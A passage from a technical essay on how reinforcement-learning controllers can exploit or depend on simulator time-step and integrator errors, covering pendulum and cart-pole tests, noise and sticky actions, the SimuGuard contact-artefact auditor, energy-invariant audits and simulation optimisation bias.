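A controller that fails under another integrator is fragile, but it did not necessarily exploit its native simulator. Explicit Euler at 50 ms is also a harsh test because it adds energy, so a controller that fails there may still work on a real pendulum.

The finer simulations are more informative. Both Euler rules are first-order, so for small enough steps the error in the return should be roughly proportional to h. Doubling the halved return at the fine step and subtracting the return at the coarse step then cancels most of this error and estimates the return at h = 0. For the published pendulum formula, the estimate is −168 with the semi-implicit rule and −291 with the explicit one. The two should agree, so the steps are evidently too coarse for a precise estimate, but both estimates are below the native return of −150. For the large network, the estimates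 are −149 and −140, no worse than its native −149.

The cart-pole formula shows the same pattern. Its native return is 334, but its estimates are 254 and 298. The large network's native return is 383, and its estimates are 380 and 381. So in both tasks, the native simulator probably inflates the formula's score but barely inflates a competent controller's.

The rotating orbits explain how the pendulum formula could benefit from simulation error. From some starts, the rod would rotate forever in an accurate simulation, but the coarse native step brings it to rest at the top. The resulting reward disappears when the error does, so it meets the definition of exploitation, even if nothing in the formula looks like a trick. The formula's average gain is uncertain because the published averages stop at 25 ms and the semi-implicit orbits were proved only at 10 ms and below. The control interval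 also shrank along with the physics step, so part of the gain may come from holding each action for 50 ms. Running the formula with 50 ms decisions and a 1 ms physics step would separate the effect of the control interval from that of the physics step.

### Policies that hardly depend on the test step

Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found much less dependence on the time step. They trained neural network policies with 13 variants of their algorithms and competing ones, then ran the deterministic version of each policy at five time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05. The task was a linear system with a quadratic cost and an added neural network representing unknown forces. In the main test, an adversary adjusted that network within fixed limits to maximize the policy's cost.

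Over this hundredfold range, no variant's average cost rose by more than about 4%. The best variant went from 0.434 to 0.445. The researchers attribute this rise to the cost function, which includes a final term proportional to the step.

Several differences from the pendulum study could explain the contrast. The cost is an integral over time, so halving the step does not double it. The motion is linear apart from the added forces, and the task has no swing-up, where a small difference in speed at the top determines whether the pendulum succeeds or rotates endlessly. The policies are smooth networks, whereas the published pendulum formula divides by cos θ and so switches abruptly when the rod passes the horizontal.

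The tests were also less likely to find a rare failure. Each result averages five runs, each with a single starting state, and the tests used the adversary to search for harmful forces but did not search for harmful starting states. Cyranka and colleagues needed such a search to discover that their large cart-pole network, which also had almost constant average returns, could lose control of the cart.

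The results are less reassuring for a second task in the same paper, in which the policy has to move a nonlinear oscillator with 200 state variables from one resting position to another. For one policy trained without an adversary, the cost in the adversarial test rose from about 2.6 at the finest step to about 5.1 at the coarsest. For a policy trained with the same type of gradient but against an adversary, the cost stayed near 0.73 for steps up to 0.01. With randomly chosen forces, the costs of all the policies barely changed with the step, so testing only in average conditions can miss a policy's heavy dependence on the step in bad ones.

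### Noise during training

Another way to make policies less sensitive is to add noise to the simulator, which is older and simpler than training against an adversary. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. Their simulator updated once every 100 ms, and they expected noise to moderate some effects of this coarse step. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek a light, with no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran each combination of task and noise level five times.

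They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match depended on the noise level and was very good with realistic noise. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the time step, because noise may have helped by covering errors in the sensor model.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) gives a more precise reason for adding randomness. A simulator models some interactions between robot and environment that the controller is supposed to use. It also has features that exist only because the programmer had to choose something, which Jakobi calls *implementation aspects*. If these vary at random from trial to trial, a controller that depends on them scores well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore them.

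Jakobi tested the idea with deliberately crude simulators. The evolved controllers performed a simple memory task on a real Khepera and steered another robot towards a triangle rather than a square under very noisy conditions. Controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the robots. He warns that the hardest part is identifying the implementation aspects, since many are subtle side effects of the modelling. The physics step and the integrator, which a real robot does not have, are implementation aspects in his sense, and ordinary sensor noise does not vary them.

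The 2007 review *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* reports that solutions can evolve to rely on noise when its level is unreasonably high, though too much noise is better than too little. The hanging pendulum shows how a controller could come to rely on noise. With a little noise, the rod never stays exactly at the bottom, so a formula that commands no torque there can still earn a good return. If the same formula runs without noise, the rod can hang motionless forever.

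Noise also cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), researchers added a cautious amount of noise to the sensors, motors and environment, and the evolved controllers generally worked on the real robots. But some motion patterns did not transfer well, such as moving in small circles, which the simulated robots did to hold their positions when they had to spread out. The researchers blamed the simplified motion model and planned to improve it.

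### Sticky actions and random steps

Atari games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning, are deterministic apart from the player's actions, so an algorithm can succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses without using the screen image. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proposed *sticky actions*, where the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. An algorithm that searched for a good fixed sequence scored far worse with sticky actions than without them. Sticky actions therefore work against memorised actions, which are a different problem from integration error.

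For a policy that reacts to the state, sticky actions mainly act as a random delay. In the example x' = u with u = −Kx, let each action be sticky with probability p. Working out the average squared distance from one decision to the next shows that it shrinks to zero only if

KΔ < 2·(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The limit on KΔ is 2 without sticky actions and 1.2 with p = 0.25, so training with sticky actions forces a lower gain. If such a policy later runs without them, its control interval can be up to 1.67 times as long before it becomes unstable. The lower gain also makes control slower. With KΔ = 1, the body would reach the target in a single decision without sticky actions, but with them it overshoots at random. Sticky actions don't change the physics step or the integrator, so a policy can still exploit the errors of both.

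A more direct remedy is to randomise the steps. Nguyen's training, described earlier, randomised the control interval but kept the physics step at 2 ms. How often the interval changes also matters. Suppose it is 10 ms or 50 ms with equal probability and changes at every decision. The average squared distance in the same example then shrinks for any K below about 46 per second. A policy with K = 45 meets this condition, but at a constant 50 ms each decision multiplies the distance by −1.25 and the body never settles. If the interval is instead fixed within each episode, training includes the constant 50 ms case, and K has to stay below 40 for the body to settle. This is a reason to vary the interval from trial to trial, as Jakobi's method does with implementation aspects.

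The range of physics steps needs similar care, because a policy trained with explicit Euler at many steps would still find extra energy in every episode. Mixing integrators with different errors would make that energy less reliable. Including some episodes with a fine step would penalise policies that need a coarse one, but it takes more computing time. If half the simulated time uses a 50 ms step and the other half a 10 ms step, the simulation needs three times as many physics updates as it would at 50 ms alone.

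## How dependence on the step is tested

Running a trained policy at a fine time step takes far less computation than training one at that step, because a test needs only a few hundred episodes. If the return falls in the finer simulator, the policy may have exploited an error in the coarser one, it may be fragile, or it may be making decisions at an unfamiliar rate. To distinguish these explanations, a test must change one property of the simulator at a time.

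### Refining the physics step

The tester first runs the policy in its native simulator from a fixed set of starting states, then repeats the runs with the physics step h halved but the control interval Δ and the episode length in seconds unchanged. In the Gym pendulum, where h and Δ are equal, this means holding each torque for two steps of 25 ms and giving the policy an observation only after the second.

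Some engine settings can change along with the step. At 1/60 s, for example, MuJoCo needs a longer contact time constant than its default. A tester who halves the step and goes back to the default also makes the ground stiffer, so the comparison mixes the effects of the smaller step and the stiffer ground.

Returns must also be on a common time scale, which Tallec and colleagues achieve by weighting rewards by time. This matters if the simulator adds a reward at every physics step. If it gives one reward per decision and Δ stays fixed, the returns are already comparable.

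One halving shows whether the return changes, and a second shows whether it is converging. Suppose two pendulum policies, A and B, have these returns under a first-order integrator:

| Physics step | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms (native) | −150 | −155 |
| 25 ms | −180 | −157 |
| 12.5 ms | −195 | −158 |
| Estimated limit | −210 | −159 |

With an integrator of order p, each halving should shrink the change in the return by a factor of about 2ᵖ. A's return changes by 30 points and then by 15, and B's by 2 and then by 1, so both fit p = 1. The last two values then give an estimate of the limit:

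J_0 ≈ J_{h/4} + (J_{h/4} − J_{h/2})/(2ᵖ − 1)

Policy A scores higher than policy B in the native simulator but about 51 points lower in the limit. The simulator inflates A's return by 60 points and B's by 4, so a bias that favours every policy equally cannot explain A's score. Grid-transfer tests for flow controllers use the same logic when they include an uncontrolled run on each grid.

If the changes do not shrink at the expected rate, the steps may still be too large, or the motion may include impacts, where the integrator's order does not apply. If the return is the same at every step size, the step is not the problem, but the simulator may still contain an error that a smaller step does not remove.

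### Changing the integrator, the engine and the training

| Change | What stays the same | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|
| Halve h | Policy, Δ, duration | Errors of the physics step from effects of the decision rate |
| Change Δ at a fine h | Policy, h, duration | Dependence on the decision rate from errors of the physics step |
| Switch the integrator | Policy, h, Δ | Behaviour that needs one rule's errors from behaviour that does not |
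| Switch the engine | Policy, Δ, robot model | Faults in one engine's contact rules or code from errors that shrink with h |
| Retrain at a fine h | Δ, algorithm, amount of training | Adaptation to coarse physics from a task that is harder with accurate physics |

Two integrators that solve the same equations should give results that approach the same limit as the time step h shrinks. If the estimated limits differ, as they did for the published pendulum formula, either the steps are still too large or one of the programs has an error.

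Switching engines can reveal a fault that remains at smaller time steps, but it usually changes the contact model too, so a disagreement between engines doesn't show which is wrong unless a result breaks a physical limit. Zhou and colleagues used such a limit to compare PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, an engine that guarantees that no step ends with bodies intersecting. They ran 13 difficult contact scenes without a robot, so no body should have moved much faster than in free fall from the highest starting point. In one scene, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and in PhysX the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. The other two engines stayed within the limit in every scene.

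Retraining comes last because it takes the most computing time and its result is the hardest to interpret. Training runs differ by chance, so each step size needs several. Each policy should then run at both steps. This would also help explain the fivefold increase in jerkiness that Fu and colleagues found when they retrained a humanoid at a coarse step. If the policy from the standard simulator became five times jerkier as soon as it ran at the coarse step, rougher physics would be enough to explain the increase. If it stayed smooth, the jerkiness would come from what the retrained policy had learned. Comparing the two policies' returns at the coarse step would then help show whether the retrained policy had adapted or had trained badly. Its return should be higher than the standard policy's if it had adapted, and lower if it had trained badly.

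### Replay and closed-loop reruns

A policy can mask a change in the physics by correcting for it. Replay prevents this by running the same recorded actions from the same starting state in both simulators, so any difference in the motion must come from the simulators. In a closed-loop rerun, the policy observes the new motion and chooses new actions, so the rerun measures how the changed physics and the policy's response together affect performance.

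An unstable system can fail a replay of recorded torques even if the policy would control it well. Near the top, a deviation of the Gym pendulum grows roughly as exp(3.9t). If a finer step shifts the rod by 0.0001 radians during the replay, the rod is far from upright after about two and a half seconds. For the rod to stay up for the full ten seconds, the shift would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ radians. That is less than ordinary rounding error, so no step is fine enough. With the policy in control, the same shift would disappear within a few decisions.

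*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends replaying a sample of successful simulated trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. The team advises doing this before generating a large dataset, because an unnoticed artefact would end up in thousands of training examples.

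The advice is sensible for filtering training data, since losing some good examples does less harm than teaching a false movement. But if "replay" means repeating recorded actions, the filter will remove many sound behaviours that depend on balance, and the dataset will favour movements that work without feedback. A closed-loop rerun at the smaller step is a better test of a policy. A policy can also fail even when its replay succeeds. The recorded commands for the body that crept towards a whole number worked in the exact system, but its controller did not.

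### SimuGuard

SimuGuard, an auditing tool that Zhou and colleagues described in October 2026, makes the most thorough use of both methods. It attaches to existing robot benchmarks, which score a policy by how often it completes a task. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

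SimuGuard records the motor commands before every physics step. After the step, it records the position and velocity of each body and the force and depth of each contact. In a check, 59 simulated objects moved identically with the recorder on and off. Video can't replace these records because the whole event happens between two camera frames.

The detector looks for objects that start moving at a contact faster than the robot or gravity can explain. It works in three stages:

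- It selects objects that have touched something in the last 40 ms, are moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, which is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. The object must then travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
- It compares the object's peak speed with the speed of a free fall from the height it has dropped, and keeps the event only if the ratio is above 1.5.
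- It discards the event if the robot was pushing something that carried the object along at a similar speed.

Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 detected events on the can task to be physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult comparison clips. The detector was much less reliable on two other benchmarks, where only 26% and 30% of the checked detections were real. It can find episodes for a person to examine, but its raw counts should not be used in a score without that check.

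Exact replay needs more than the recorded commands. PhysX cannot fully restore a saved state once bodies are touching, and trajectories that start from such a state drift apart by millimetres to centimetres. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds each scene and replays it from the beginning. On a MuJoCo benchmark, it also has to restore the solver's *warm start*, the earlier solution from which the solver begins its next calculation. All 400 replays that restored the warm start matched their recordings to the last bit, while none of the 33 replays without it did.

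A rerun repeats the recorded commands with one simulation parameter changed. Changing the parameter from the first step proved uninformative, because it altered the grasp and everything after it, and rescued even failures in which nothing had been ejected. So the researchers kept the first part of each episode identical and made the change 0.1 s before the ejection. The table gives the results for the 21 failed can episodes with an ejection. (The speeds also include 16 successful episodes in which the can was ejected.)

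| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 m/s on the speed at which PhysX separates bodies | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times as heavy | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The last row shows why the outcome alone is poor evidence of a cause. Only the speed limit stopped the can's violent motion. With more iterations, the can still flew at 11 m/s, but 12 failures became successes because a can that flies differently may land back in the basket.

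Across five tasks with thin-walled containers or stacked bowls, LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. The artefact may not have caused all 40. When the researchers limited only the ejected object's separation speed, for 0.3 s, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. The same change turned 10 of 19 successes with an artefact into failures. The actions recorded after an ejection are the policy's response to an object that has flown away, so they may make no sense if the object stays put. The limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artefact.

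If the policy is allowed to respond, a second attempt can succeed by luck, because LingBot-VA samples its actions at random. In one experiment, it took control one second before the ejection in each of the 21 failed can episodes. It succeeded in 10 with the physics unchanged and in 15 with a limit on the can's speed. A tester who ran only the speed-limited version would have credited the limit with all 15 successes.

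### A threshold in metres

The ejections came from the false overlap described earlier, which had a median depth of 21.5 mm. The can and the basket wall were actually about 15 mm apart in the typical case, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step.

To find the closest points of two shapes, the engine builds triangles from their corners and discards any triangle that is too thin or small to be useful. The version of PhysX in the benchmark discarded a triangle with edges ab and ac if

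|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. This removes every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², which is reasonable in a scene the size of a building but not for the small pieces of a basket wall. Having lost a triangle it needed, the search stopped at the wrong points. The engine then measured to the far side of the wall and reported the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap.

The physics step h does not appear in this condition, so reducing it would not remove the ejections. Someone who tested only by reducing h could conclude that the ejections were real.

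A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit to about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code on its own with the recorded positions of 20 false contacts. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, which left the depth of four real contacts unchanged. They then changed only this constant in a copy of the engine and ran LingBot-VA in new episodes. It succeeded in 98 of 100, against 89 of 100 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artefact fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, the success rate barely changed (719 of 780, against 721).

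The faulty physics had therefore made this policy look worse than it was, whereas exploiting an error makes a policy look better. The same ejections occurred with the benchmark's own scripted controller, which receives the exact position of every object. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the released engine might have learned to keep objects away from thin walls, which would be harmless but pointless on a real robot.

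The fault may also have affected which policy appeared to be best. HyVLA ranked first of five models in the released engine but fourth on a real robot. The ranking in the repaired engine almost exactly matched the real one. But the top four models succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of 30 real trials, so their true order is uncertain.

### Auditing what should stay constant

SimuGuard's free-fall check is a rough check on energy. Systems without contacts can be checked more strictly, because their equations imply exact relations between the simulated values. Some relations hold in every state. For example, the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1, and an arm's joint angles determine where its fingertip is. Others hold along a path. For example, the energy of an arm without motors or friction stays constant as it moves.

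Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael built a diagnostic from such relations. It measures how far a simulator violates each relation, relative to the size of the relation's terms, and compares the violations with those of a reference simulator. They tested it on 15 deliberate faults in Acrobot and Reacher, including wrong masses, a missing force term, swapped observations, explicit Euler in place of RK4, and Acrobot's standard step of 0.2 s in place of 0.005 s. Without measurement noise, it detected all 15 faults and identified which relations each one broke. It reported no faults in two correct simulators.

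A second stage tests whether changing one physical parameter can explain the violation. It identified the right parameter for all seven faults caused by a wrong parameter. For explicit Euler and the coarse step, it correctly found that no such change could explain the data. It gave the same result for the missing force term, so it cannot distinguish integration errors from errors in the equations. Refining the step can distinguish them, because the energy error shrinks if it comes from the integrator but levels off if it comes from the equations.

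The energy relation can reveal a fault in the model only if the fault's effect exceeds the integrator's energy drift, so a coarse step can hide mistakes unrelated to integration. At Acrobot's standard step of 0.2 s, the drift hides even a 30% error in a physical parameter, but at 0.05 s the diagnostic found errors of 0.1% in the second link's mass and the first link's length.

A separate 40-second run without motor torque had smaller drifts than those given earlier: 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ at a step of 0.2 s, 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.05 s and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 0.01 s. The amount of drift evidently depends on the motion and how it is measured. In this run, shortening the step from 0.2 to 0.05 s reduced the drift by a factor of about 940, and shortening it from 0.05 to 0.01 s reduced it by a further factor of about 3,100. RK4's energy loss on a simple oscillator shrinks with the fifth power of the step h, which would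 give factors of 1,024 and 3,125. This close agreement is good evidence that the drift comes from the integrator.

Returns are a poor substitute for this kind of audit. In another experiment, the researchers added a bonus based on Acrobot's energy to speed up learning. They calculated the energy with a formula from a model whose mass was wrong by 100%, and the policy still learned about as fast as with the correct formula.

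The audit also found the timing mismatch in Reacher's observation. It was detectable because, within a single observation, the sines and cosines satisfied their relation about nine orders of magnitude more accurately than the fingertip satisfied its own. After the researchers added one call that recalculates the positions at the end of the step, the mismatch fell from 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

In a system with motors and friction, energy should change by exactly the work of the motors minus the losses. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael used this balance to estimate the friction in a motorised Acrobot. When they calculated the work in each step from the average of the power at its start and end, the estimates were within 0.33% in 14 of 15 configurations. When they used only the power at the start, they got an estimate in only two configurations, with errors of up to 96%. Checking the energy balance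 therefore introduces its own discretisation error, which can be mistaken for a fault in the simulator.

The same energy balance can directly test for some kinds of exploitation. If a suspicious policy's energy rises by more than its motors supply, and both the surplus and the policy's return shrink as h gets smaller, the policy was exploiting integration error. The method is hard to apply to walking robots because impacts remove energy in ways that are difficult to account for. The researchers searched for exact relations on two simulated robots with ground contact and found none.

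### How long two trajectories can be compared

The researchers also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 environments, running both releases in each pair from the same starting state with the same actions. All 275 pairs without MuJoCo produced bit-for-bit identical results. Most of the MuJoCo pairs differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴, as would be expected if a newer build of the engine performed the same operations in a different order.

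The exception was the inverted double pendulum, two linked rods on a cart. In 13 pairs of releases, the states differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps. By the end it was between 0.045 and 10, the most that the observation allows. The physics had not changed between these releases, but the result looked like the biggest physics change in the audit because the system is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences between states grow exponentially.

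If two simulators differ by d at the start, the difference after n steps is roughly

d·10^(n/32)

Suppose comparing two trajectories is useful until they differ by 0.01. Rounding error alone produces that difference after about 440 steps, and an initial difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to it after 128. Making the physics step ten times finer cuts the initial difference tenfold with a first-order integrator, which keeps the comparison useful for only 32 more steps. With RK4, it adds 128 steps, until rounding error sets the limit. Beyond that limit, neither trajectory can usefully be called correct.

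A tester can still compare the physics over one step, or over short stretches that restart from a reference, as Erez and colleagues did with contact engines. The rate at which small differences between states grow limits how long these stretches can be. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this rate for neural networks that predict a robot's motion, by starting two copies of a network from almost identical states and giving them the same commands. The procedure works equally well with a physics engine, but it measures growth under fixed commands. A policy that keeps the system stable may allow much longer comparisons.

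However, small differences over one step do not guarantee that a policy will perform similarly. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of one learned simulator on data from a MuJoCo robot model. All 18 then predicted the MuJoCo model's behavior more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of the 18 failed on the MuJoCo model, whereas those trained in the original could walk. Learned simulators make different errors from integrators, but this result is a good reason to test the policy as well as the simulator.

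### Comparing returns as distributions

Once individual trajectories have diverged, the remaining question is whether the policy earns similar returns across many episodes. Suppose the returns vary with a standard deviation σ in both simulators, and each runs n episodes. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ·√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the returns of episodes that share a starting state. With σ = 90 and unrelated episodes, it takes about 800 episodes in each simulator before a difference of 9 points is twice the standard error. If matching the starts raises ρ to 0.9, about 80 are enough. Chaos reduces this benefit, because episodes with the same start become less and less alike.

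If a finer step makes a policy fail from 1% of its starts, a sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including none of those starts. The tester should therefore also compare the worst returns, and search for bad starts as Cyranka and colleagues did.

Singh points out that overlapping pieces of one recording are not separate samples. With only four independent trajectories, an exact test that randomly swaps the labels of the two methods cannot give a two-sided p-value below 1/8, however consistent the results are. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael treated pieces of the same trajectory as independent, one version of their test gave false positives in 10.2% of comparisons, although they had set the rate to 1%. Tests on whole trajectories stayed close to the intended rate.

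### Simulation optimisation bias

Even a large sample of episodes is misleading if it comes from the simulators that selected the policy. The simulation optimisation bias of Muratore and colleagues measures this effect for simulators with random parameters. Let Ĵ_n(π) be a policy's average return on n randomly drawn simulators, and J(π) its average over all the simulators that could have been drawn. For any fixed policy, the average of Ĵ_n(π) over repeated draws equals J(π). But the highest value of Ĵ_n is always at least as high as the value for any one policy, so

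E[max Ĵ_n(π)] ≥ max J(π)

The difference between the two sides is the bias. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each simulator shifts each policy's return independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points. When returns are averaged over four simulators, the highest-scoring policy will appear about 15 points better than it is. With 100 simulators, the excess falls to about 3 points.

A policy's return tends to be inflated on the simulators used to train it. The simplest way to measure this is to run the chosen policy on new parameter draws and see how far its return falls. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. They train reference policies on newly drawn simulators and compare the candidate with each reference policy on the simulators used to train that reference. The reference policy's return is inflated there, so on average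 the comparison overstates the candidate's shortfall, provided that training finds the best policy for those simulators. If even this overestimate is small, more simulators would bring little improvement, but if it is large, training continues with more of them.

The calculation cannot detect an error that all the simulators share. If every one uses explicit Euler at 50 ms, the total overestimate of a policy's return splits into two parts:

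Ĵ_n(π) − J_0(π) = [Ĵ_n(π) − J_h(π)] + [J_h(π) − J_0(π)]

Here J_h and J_0 are averages over all possible parameters, at step h and under the exact equations. Testing on new draws reveals the first part, which shrinks as n grows. The second part is the simulation gap. A policy that gains 30 points from integration error in every simulator keeps them on any number of new draws, and the reference policies can exploit the same error. The estimated bias can then be small even when the gap is large.

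Randomizing the time step and the integrator along with the other parameters helps only partly, because the average is then taken over a mixture of inaccurate simulators, not the exact equations. To estimate the second part, the tester has to run the frozen policy at time steps h, h/2 and h/4, with the same parameter draws and starting states at each step size.
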